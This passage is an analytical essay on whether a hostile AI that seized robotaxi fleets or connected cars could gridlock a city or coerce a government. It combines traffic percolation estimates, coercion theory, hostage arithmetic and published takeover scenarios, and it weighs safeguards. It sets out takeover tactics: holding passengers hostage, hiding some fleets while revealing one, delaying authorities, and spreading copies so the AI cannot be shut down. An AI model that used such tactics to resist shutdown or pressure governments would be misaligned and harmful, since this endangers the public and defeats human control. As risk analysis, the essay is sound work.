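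Remote staff are a second shared weakness. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet then numbering 3,000, or about one person for every 43 cars. About half work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). They answer requests from the cars but don't drive them, so a small team is enough as long as the requests come at different times.

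A power cut makes them all ask at once. Suppose each request takes one person a minute. If all 829 cars in the blackout asked together and all 70 people helped, the last car would wait:

$$\frac{829}{70} \approx 12 \text{ minutes}$$

A robotaxi that gets help at one dark traffic light might drive a block, reach another and have to request help again. Losing the phone network is worse, because the car then can't request help at all. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out both problems to ABC7 San Francisco after the July fireworks.

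Each stopped car also delays others, including other robotaxis. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some Waymos were blocking other Waymos in December, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first. That is hard to do with a system that handles each car separately.

Waymo has since changed its software so that it can alert all its cars in an area to a power outage, and they don't need to send a query about every dark traffic light, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This should make a repeat of the December stoppage less likely, but a hostile controller could command the cars to stop and to ignore remote staff. Stops like the 96% that ended when a car drove on would then require a tow truck.

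### How scattered cars can cut a city into pieces

No city has yet had thousands of cars stop at once. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) estimated how this would affect Manhattan, using percolation theory, the mathematics of when scattered pieces join up. For example, percolation theory can give the chance that some of the stones dropped at random into a stream will form an unbroken line from bank to bank.

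The study began with a computer simulation of a straight three-lane road. The simulated drivers kept a safe distance and changed lanes when that helped them and their neighbours. After 100 seconds, a random selection of cars stopped abruptly, and the other drivers tried to get round them. Traffic stopped completely in about 85% of the runs and slowed sharply in the rest. The runs covered every possible share of stopped cars, up to all of them, so the 85% is not the chance of gridlock in a real attack.

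The outcome depended on the number of disabled cars per kilometre of lane, and hardly at all on the number of working cars. An ordinary jam builds up gradually as more cars arrive, but in these runs the road closed at once because the disabled cars already formed a barrier.

A barrier needs a stopped car in every lane, with each one too close to its neighbour for another car to weave between them. Vivek and colleagues set the smallest usable gap, $s$, at 14 metres from the centre of one car to the centre of the next. For a road of length $L$ with $\ell$ lanes and $\rho$ disabled cars per kilometre of lane, they estimate the chance of a complete blockage as:

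$$P = 1 - \left[1 - \left(\frac{s}{L}\right)^{\ell-1}\left(2-\frac{s}{L}\right)^{\ell-1}\right]^{(L\rho)^{\ell}}$$

For two lanes, the product inside the square brackets is the chance that one randomly placed car in each lane leaves too small a gap. The exponent is the number of ways to pick one disabled car from each lane. On a two-lane road one kilometre long, with six disabled cars in each lane, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs:

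$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.0278)^{36} \approx 64\%$$

With three lanes and the same six cars in each, the chance falls to about 15%, because three stopped cars have to line up. On a one-lane road, a single stopped car is enough. The formula closely matched the simulations and a test in which Vivek and colleagues "disabled" random cars in recordings of American traffic.

They then took a digital map of Manhattan and randomly marked each street as open or blocked, using the probability from the formula. They measured how large a network of connected streets remained.

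| Disabled cars | Effect in Manhattan |
|---|---|
| fewer than about 2,500 in total | over 95% of streets stay open |
| about 5 per kilometre of lane | disruptive traffic jams generally begin |
| up to 10 per kilometre of lane | small areas lose their connection, but most people can still reach a hospital |
| 13 per kilometre of lane | the street network breaks into separate pieces |
| 20 per kilometre of lane | almost every road is impassable |

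The threshold of 13 corresponds to about 10% of the cars that would fit bumper to bumper on Manhattan's streets, or about 30% of the cars there in moderate traffic.

The model assumes that the cars all stop at the same moment, at random places, and that nobody has yet moved any of them. It also leaves out the jams that build up behind a partial blockage. Vivek and colleagues simulated these jams separately and found that cars slowed down well before the threshold. In one run, 2,500 disabled cars left Manhattan as a whole connected but blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. The threshold is therefore a reasonable estimate of when a city's road network becomes disconnected, but people can be harmed well before that point.

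### Robotaxis compared with the threshold

Today's robotaxis are far too few to reach it. San Francisco has roughly 1,900 kilometres of streets. If they average two lanes, the city has about 3,800 kilometres of lane, and 1,000 robotaxis come to:

$$\frac{1{,}000}{3{,}800} \approx 0.26 \text{ per kilometre of lane}$$

That is one fiftieth of Manhattan's threshold. Moderate traffic in the study works out at about 43 cars per kilometre of lane. If San Francisco's streets were that busy, robotaxis would make up about 0.6% of the traffic, compared with the 30% needed. San Francisco's different street plan would change the threshold somewhat, but very unlikely by a factor of fifty.

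Concentrating the cars in Manhattan would not reach the threshold either. Manhattan has about 800 kilometres of streets, or around 2,000 kilometres of lane if they average two and a half lanes, so reaching the threshold would take about 26,000 disabled cars. Waymo's whole American fleet is 4,488 cars, about a sixth of that number.

The power cut shows that stalled robotaxis can do harm below the threshold. Even if all 829 Waymos had stopped at once in the third of San Francisco without power, there would have been only about 0.7 per kilometre of lane. The cars that did stall still delayed an ambulance and two fire crews. Dark traffic lights had already slowed the city that evening, so the same number of cars might do less harm on a normal day. But Gioino reports that a single Waymo blocked ambulances in Austin, Texas, during a shooting in March 2026.

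### What private cars would add

The risk is much greater if private cars are included. Vivek and colleagues counted more than 40 million internet-connected cars on American roads, and found that Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each made about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. They estimate that if all the cars from one of these companies stopped during rush hour, Manhattan's street network would have an over 40% chance of splitting into disconnected parts, and an over 95% chance if two companies' cars stopped.

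A private car doesn't need to drive itself to help block a street. An attacker only has to make it stop, whereas ramming requires control of the steering and accelerator, so a blockage is the more realistic threat from ordinary connected cars.

The estimate is still somewhat high for an attack through one carmaker, because it assumes that every car the company ever sold is online and that an outsider could stop it remotely. Older cars have no connection, and different models may run different software. Cars parked at the kerb or in a garage would not block traffic. In moderate traffic the threshold is 30% of the cars on the road, so an attacker would need to control all the cars from about three large companies.

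Vivek and colleagues suggest dividing connected cars among many separate networks. With 20 networks, each serving 5% of the cars, an attacker who broke into one would have less than a 10% chance of splitting the city. This is sensible protection against a human hacker with limited time, but it would be weaker against a very capable AI, which might attack many networks at once. Each extra break-in would still increase the risk of detection.

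### Clearing the streets

People can also move the cars. Tow crews, police and drivers cleared or waited out every jam in the table, mostly within hours, and a stopped car does no lasting damage to the road. Clearing cars from deep snow is harder, but after a blizzard stranded hundreds of vehicles on Chicago's Lake Shore Drive in February 2011, crews reopened the road in about a day and a half.

If 1,000 robotaxis stopped across San Francisco, 100 crews could clear them in two and a half hours, assuming each crew needs 15 minutes to reach a car and drag it to the kerb. At the same rate of 400 cars an hour, clearing 26,000 cars from Manhattan would take 65 hours, or nearly three days.

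Traffic could start moving again before crews had cleared every car. On the two-lane road from the earlier example, the chance of a complete blockage falls from 99% with 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane to 22% with three. Crews could restore traffic even sooner by first opening one lane along each main road. Many private cars would also have a driver on board who could help push the car aside.

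Tow trucks sent to clear the streets would get stuck in the same jams, so they might have to work inwards from the edge of the blocked area. Some cars would have locked wheels, making them harder to tow. A hostile controller could also keep a few robotaxis moving and send them back into cleared streets until their batteries ran down or the police disabled them. Even so, these obstacles seem likely to extend the work from hours to days, rather than to months.

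The recovery argument is weak because some people can't wait a few hours. A 40-minute delay can kill someone having a heart attack, and a small fire can spread through a building in less time. The danger would be greatest if the cars stopped during another disaster. After the December power cut, San Francisco officials asked whether stalled robotaxis might obstruct an evacuation following a major earthquake, according to The Star's *After power outage, San Francisco wonders* (2025). Deaths could then far exceed anything in the recorded incidents, even if every street reopened the next day.

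Authorities can also keep a fleet off the road after it has failed once. After the Wuhan outage, China reportedly stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles and suspended Baidu's service in the city, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed U.S. federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

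A city can manage without robotaxis for as long as necessary, much as an airport can without delivery drones nearby. Taking private cars off the road would be far more disruptive, because millions of people use them to get to work. If a carmaker lost control of its vehicles, their owners might have to leave them parked until the company regained control or mechanics disconnected each car from the network.

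## Whether commandeered fleets could coerce a government

A hostile AI that controlled Waymo's whole fleet might kill several hundred to several thousand people, or delay ambulances until crews cleared the streets. Neither would put it in charge of a country. Until machines can run power stations, repair servers and make new computer chips, an AI that seizes power needs people to cooperate. The harm a fleet can do therefore matters for a takeover mainly if the threat of more harm would make a government give in.

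### What makes a threat work

Thomas Schelling's "The Diplomacy of Violence," the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguishes coercion from brute force. An army that captures a bridge uses brute force, and it succeeds if it is stronger than the defenders. Coercion works through fear, so it can get people to do things that nobody could do for them. In Schelling's example, a police officer who knocks a suspect out has to carry him to jail, but an officer who uses a painful hold and eases it whenever the suspect moves forward gets him to walk there.

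For coercion to work, the victim has to know what the coercer wants and expect more harm if they refuse. The victim also has to believe that giving in will stop the harm, because someone who expects to die either way has no reason to comply. Giving in also has to be less bad for the victim than the threatened harm, so coercion is impossible between enemies whose interests are completely opposed.

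Damage already done helps coerce a government mostly as a sign of what may follow. Denmark suffered little destruction in the Second World War by European standards, but Schelling counts its submission to Germany as a success for violence because the Danes yielded to the threat of what Germany could do. Germany's V-2 rockets killed about 2,700 people in Britain without changing the government's mind. Schelling writes that the V-2 needed "a punitive payload worth carrying". Each rocket carried about a tonne, as much as 440 of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones can carry.

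Frightening the public also does not necessarily frighten a government. Churchill worried in 1940 that Londoners might panic, mainly because the bombs disrupted work and transport, but a few casualties were not going to change his decisions.

The book's second chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, adds that a threat requires believable intentions as well as the means to carry it out. An AI that had already killed people with a few cars would have little trouble convincing a government that it intended to carry out its threats.

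### Punishing civilians and stopping armies

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape compared two ways of coercing a country from the air. Punishment hurts civilians or the economy until the government gives up to spare them. Denial convinces the government that its forces cannot achieve their aim. In *Hammer and Anvil* (2022), Pape looks back on the earlier book's 40 air campaigns, from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War, and concludes that punishment is "rarely, if ever, effective". Denial accounted for most of the successes, usually with the help of ground forces.

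American bombing from 1965 to 1968 failed to make North Vietnam end its guerrilla war in the South. The bombing in 1972 killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage, but it helped get the North to negotiate. By then the North had switched to a conventional invasion, which air power and South Vietnamese troops could stop.

Pape's one possible exception is Kosovo in 1999, when Serbia gave up the province after NATO bombing that killed about 500 Serb civilians, but he thinks the threat of a ground invasion better explains the surrender. He finds that coercion, even when it works, seldom saves the attacker much time or expense compared with winning the war outright. *Bombing to Win*, an Air University article about his book, explains that a surrender counts as a major success only if it comes long before a decisive defeat.

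Some dispute this reading of history. According to a critique in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, scholars have reinterpreted many of Pape's cases since 1996, and later wars have added new evidence. Supporters of strategic bombing also argue that precision weapons have made it far more effective. Pape replies that large numbers of unguided bombs could already destroy cities and factories, so greater accuracy has mostly helped in attacks on armies.

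His sample also includes only air campaigns that took place, so it leaves out threats that worked before anyone dropped a bomb. The record may therefore make coercion look weaker than it is. But the Danes faced a German army that could occupy their country whether or not they agreed, and a robotaxi fleet has no such army behind it.

A commandeered fleet would help an AI coerce a government mainly through punishment, meaning the threat of harm. To coerce by denial, the AI would have to convince the government that nobody could switch the AI off. Hidden copies of its software might do that, but cars and parcel drones would contribute little.

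### What terrorist groups have won

Terrorism is a closer comparison than bombing, because terrorist groups also attack from inside a country without first defeating its army. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms studied the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. They had 42 policy aims between them and achieved three, or 7%. Economic sanctions, which few experts consider powerful, succeed about 34% of the time.

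Hezbollah achieved two of the three successes and the Tamil Tigers achieved the third. Abrahms classifies both as guerrilla groups because they mostly attacked military and diplomatic targets. Groups that mainly attacked civilians achieved none of their aims, although he credits al-Qaeda with limited progress towards expelling the United States from the Persian Gulf.

Abrahms argues that people judge an attacker's aims by the effects of the attack. If a group kills civilians and spreads fear, the target country concludes that the group wants to destroy its society, whatever the group demands, so concessions seem useless. Groups fighting over territory succeeded in three of eight cases, while those trying to transform or destroy a society failed in all 22.

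A hostile AI would have serious trouble convincing a government that its demands were limited. Suppose its cars killed hundreds of people and it then asked only that nobody switch it off. The government would probably suspect that it wanted much more, and would be right if the AI was attempting a takeover.

The 7% may be too low as a general success rate because a list of groups active since 2001 leaves out earlier campaigns that won and ended. Schelling cites the Jewish campaign against British rule in Palestine, where terrorism caused enough pain and frustration to influence decisions. But the British could withdraw to their own country, an option that a government told to hand over its own country doesn't have.

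The political scientist Peter Krause objects that terrorist groups may fail because they are weak, not because they use terrorism. Abrahms (2013) replies that the result holds in studies that account for a group's size, age and outside support. He adds that attacks tend to increase support for politicians who oppose concessions, such as those in Israel's Likud party.

*Rewarding Bad Behavior* (Thomas, 2014) finds terrorism more effective. In monthly data on African civil wars from 1989 to 2010, rebels who carried out more terrorist attacks were more likely to get negotiations and received more concessions. Getting a government to negotiate is itself an achievement, since 36 of the 106 rebel groups had explicitly demanded it.

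The two findings are compatible because Abrahms asks whether groups achieved their main aims, while Thomas counts smaller gains during a war. The rebels Thomas studied also had fighters who could take territory. When the state failed to protect people, some turned to the rebels for protection, which weakened the government further. A fleet of empty cars could make a government look helpless, but it couldn't offer people that protection.

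### Revealing control of the fleet

An AI that threatens to use Waymo's cars tells the government which cars to look for, whereas a kidnapper can send a photograph of the victim without revealing the hiding place.

If the AI made a threat without proof, officials might take it for a hoax. Making a hundred cars flash their lights at once would be convincing, but it would also give staff a reason to start disconnecting the other 4,400. Schelling observes that the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, but a civilian fleet is hard to hold in reserve once its operator knows that someone else controls it. Such a fleet is better suited to a single surprise attack, which would use up or expose many of the machines needed for a later threat.

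An AI that controlled several fleets could reveal one and hide the rest. The government wouldn't know how many more attacks to expect, so the threat would be stronger. However, every company with driverless machines would then have an urgent reason to take them offline.

### Keeping the threat going

Even if nobody could enter a depot, the cars would need charging. A robotaxi with a 90-kilowatt-hour battery that uses 0.25 kilowatt-hours per kilometre can travel 360 kilometres. At an average city speed of 30 kilometres an hour, that is:

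$$\frac{90}{0.25 \times 30} = 12 \text{ hours}$$

A parked car would last longer. If its computers and sensors used one kilowatt, a full battery would run them for 90 hours, or nearly four days. The threat could therefore outlast the first evening, but police would have that time to find and disable the parked cars. Delivery drones in flight would run out of charge much sooner.

Authorities could also shut down mobile networks to cut the AI off from the cars. This would be a hard decision, because people would be unable to call an ambulance, and the cars might continue with instructions they already had. The AI might also be unable to call off an attack, so the government would want to disable the cars before cutting the connection.

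Vermeer and colleagues suggest two safeguards that would help against commandeered fleets. Robots could accept software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station, and they could have an encrypted channel through which approved people could take control. Cable-only updates would slow a takeover of thousands of cars, but they would also slow urgent repairs. The override channel would need especially good protection, since an AI that broke into it would gain the same control.

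### Defending a data centre

A government that refused the AI's demands could try to switch off the computers the AI runs on. Cars could block the road to a data centre, but soldiers with armoured vehicles could push the cars aside. Technicians could also cut the building's electricity and fibre-optic cables from several kilometres away. Backup generators usually have fuel for a few days at most.

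In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky treats the vulnerability of its servers as a central problem for a hostile AI, because people who realised what was happening could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of them. He thinks the AIs would therefore want a "headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers and factories safely. Human allies might buy or rent it for them, which would make it hard for the authorities to recognise. He suggests the AIs could defend territory by force with military drones and other military equipment, or through a deal with a friendly government.

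An AI with copies running in many countries would be harder to shut down than one running in a single data centre, so it might not need to defend any particular building. Its safety would then depend on being hard to find, and parking cars around a building would only draw attention to it.

### Believing a promise to stop

A government also needs some reason to think that giving in will end the attacks. It could test a temporary truce by watching whether the cars stay still for a day. The AI could go further and return half the fleet.

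Such gestures could support a small bargain, such as leaving a set of servers running for another week. They are much less useful for a demand that the government hand over power. Once the government had given up its ability to overrule the AI, it could not enforce the AI's side of the agreement. This is close to the case of completely opposed interests, where Schelling sees no room for coercion.

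A government could threaten an AI that wants to keep running if it could shut down some of the AI's servers. The same kind of threat would not work against the vehicles alone. Schelling remarks that a threat of damage will not work against "an unmanned vehicle", because an empty car has no driver who fears a crash.

### Passengers as hostages

Schelling calls hostages the power to hurt "in its purest form", and a robotaxi fleet usually has people inside it. Waymo announced in March 2026 that it was giving 500,000 paid rides a week, double the number of a year before, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. On 17 November a spokesperson still put it at over half a million, as FutureSearch reports. If the average ride lasts 15 minutes, the number under way at an average moment is:

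$$\frac{500{,}000 \times 15}{7 \times 24 \times 60} \approx 740$$

Assuming 15-minute rides with one passenger each, an average of about 740 people are in Waymo's robotaxis at any moment, or roughly 50 in each of its 15 metropolitan areas. If rides lasted 20 minutes, the total would be about 990. If 15-minute rides carried an average of 1.5 people, it would be about 1,100, and perhaps 2,200 at times when there were twice as many rides as usual.

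Governments have made large concessions for far fewer people. In 2011 Israel released 1,027 prisoners for one captured soldier, Gilad Shalit. Abrahms's 7% doesn't cover such cases, because he excludes attacks meant only to obtain prisoners or money. Passengers would also make police reluctant to shoot at or ram the cars. Schelling cites reports that, during the Korean War, North Korean and Chinese forces housed prisoners near strategic targets to discourage bombing.

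The AI would struggle to hold passengers captive in a robotaxi, because the doors normally open from the inside and passengers can break a window or climb out whenever the car stops. The AI would have to keep the car moving, which it could do for about half a day with a full battery and a clear road.

Taking hostages doesn't guarantee that a government will obey. After Hamas and its allies took about 250 people into Gaza in October 2023, Israel released thousands of prisoners in several exchanges but also fought a long war. An AI holding robotaxi passengers hostage might therefore gain a few hours, or a limited concession, without persuading a government to give up power.

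### Fear and dependence

An attack can frighten far more people than it harms. In October 2002 two snipers killed ten people around Washington over three weeks. Schools kept children indoors, and people crouched beside their cars while buying petrol. The snipers demanded $10 million, but the authorities didn't pay and the police caught them. A robotaxi attack would probably cause even more fear, since people see such cars every day. But Abrahms's evidence on hardliners suggests that many frightened voters would want the government to shut the AI down.

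An AI could get better leverage from people's dependence on a service than from their fear. In May 2021 criminals locked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the US East Coast's fuel. The company closed the pipeline for several days and paid about $4.4 million. The attack met Schelling's conditions well. The demand was clear, and the ransom was small compared with the harm. Ransom gangs also have a commercial reason to keep their promises, because future victims won't pay if earlier ones got nothing.

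An AI could similarly refuse to let machines work. It would need no explosives or crowds, and it could end the harm by letting the machines restart. This would be a weak threat today because cities can manage without robotaxis. It would be much stronger in a country where driverless trucks carried most of the food and few people still drove for a living. Vermeer and colleagues also warn that trained repair workers might be scarce if robots had taken over much of their work.

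The threat would last only until people regained control of the machines or replaced them. That might take months in a highly automated economy. Because such an economy would depend on civilian machines, commandeering them could eventually provide the lasting leverage that today's fleets lack.

### A fleet as support for other means

A fleet might help an AI without coercing anyone, by delaying the authorities' response while the AI acted elsewhere. Amodei expects powerful AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If blocked roads delayed the authorities by ten hours, each copy of the AI could do as much thinking as a person does in 100 to 1,000 hours. That could help a great deal with breaking into computer systems, but it would help less with building weapons or moving equipment because, as Amodei notes, the physical world limits how quickly an AI can act.

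An open attack would shorten this time by alerting every government. A fleet that stopped could still block roads but cause less alarm, because it might look like an ordinary outage at first.

| The AI's other means | What a civilian fleet could add | How much it would matter |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hours of violence or up to a few days of blocked streets | Serious harm, but little lasting pressure on a government |
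| Cyberattacks | Delays for repair crews and police | Potentially large in the first hours, especially during a power cut |
| Seized weapons | Delays for soldiers and some transport | Small beside the weapons themselves |
| Human allies | Deliveries without a driver and live pictures of streets | Useful, though people can also rent vans and install cameras |

A robotaxi that can take four adults and their luggage can carry about 400 kilograms of goods, as much as 176 MK30 delivery drones. Each robotaxi also has at least a dozen cameras, and American police have already used robotaxi footage in investigations. An AI could use thousands of these cars to see where police were gathering or which roads were open, without interrupting normal service or revealing who was watching.

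Pape's account of Afghanistan in 2001 shows how much a partner on the ground can add. A month of American bombing aimed at Taliban leaders failed, but the Taliban's front lines collapsed within days once American special forces began directing air strikes in support of the Northern Alliance, an Afghan militia. Robotaxis are a very weak substitute for bombers, but an AI with armed human allies would also have people who could occupy and guard a building.

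### What writers on AI takeover expect

Writers who take the danger of AI takeover seriously mostly give civilian vehicles a minor role. Amodei asks whether a "country of geniuses" in a data centre could dominate the world through superior weapons, cyber operations, influence operations or manufacturing, but he does not list self-driving cars.

Karnofsky also puts more weight on means other than commandeered vehicles. The AIs in his scenario might make money, recruit allies, develop weapons and break into enough computer systems to disable most other people's equipment. They might also get people to manufacture robots with hidden access. Making these robots would take longer than commandeering today's cars, but they would suit the AIs' purposes better.

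A contributor to the online discussion *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* imagines an AI that first rules a country secretly through human puppets. It would then build robots, including humanoid ones to operate human machinery, and would be most vulnerable to outside attack while building them. Existing fleets could shorten this period only if they could do some of the same work, such as running factories, which robotaxis can't do.

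Vermeer and colleagues give robots the largest role. They describe a possible "robotics insurgency" in which a state or a misaligned AI uses large numbers of machines to destroy infrastructure, hinder military deployments and terrorise the public. They worry most about future robots that move easily, have skilful hands and can run an advanced AI on board. Such robots could load cargo, repair servers and guard a building. An AI that had only today's cars and delivery drones would still need people for these jobs.
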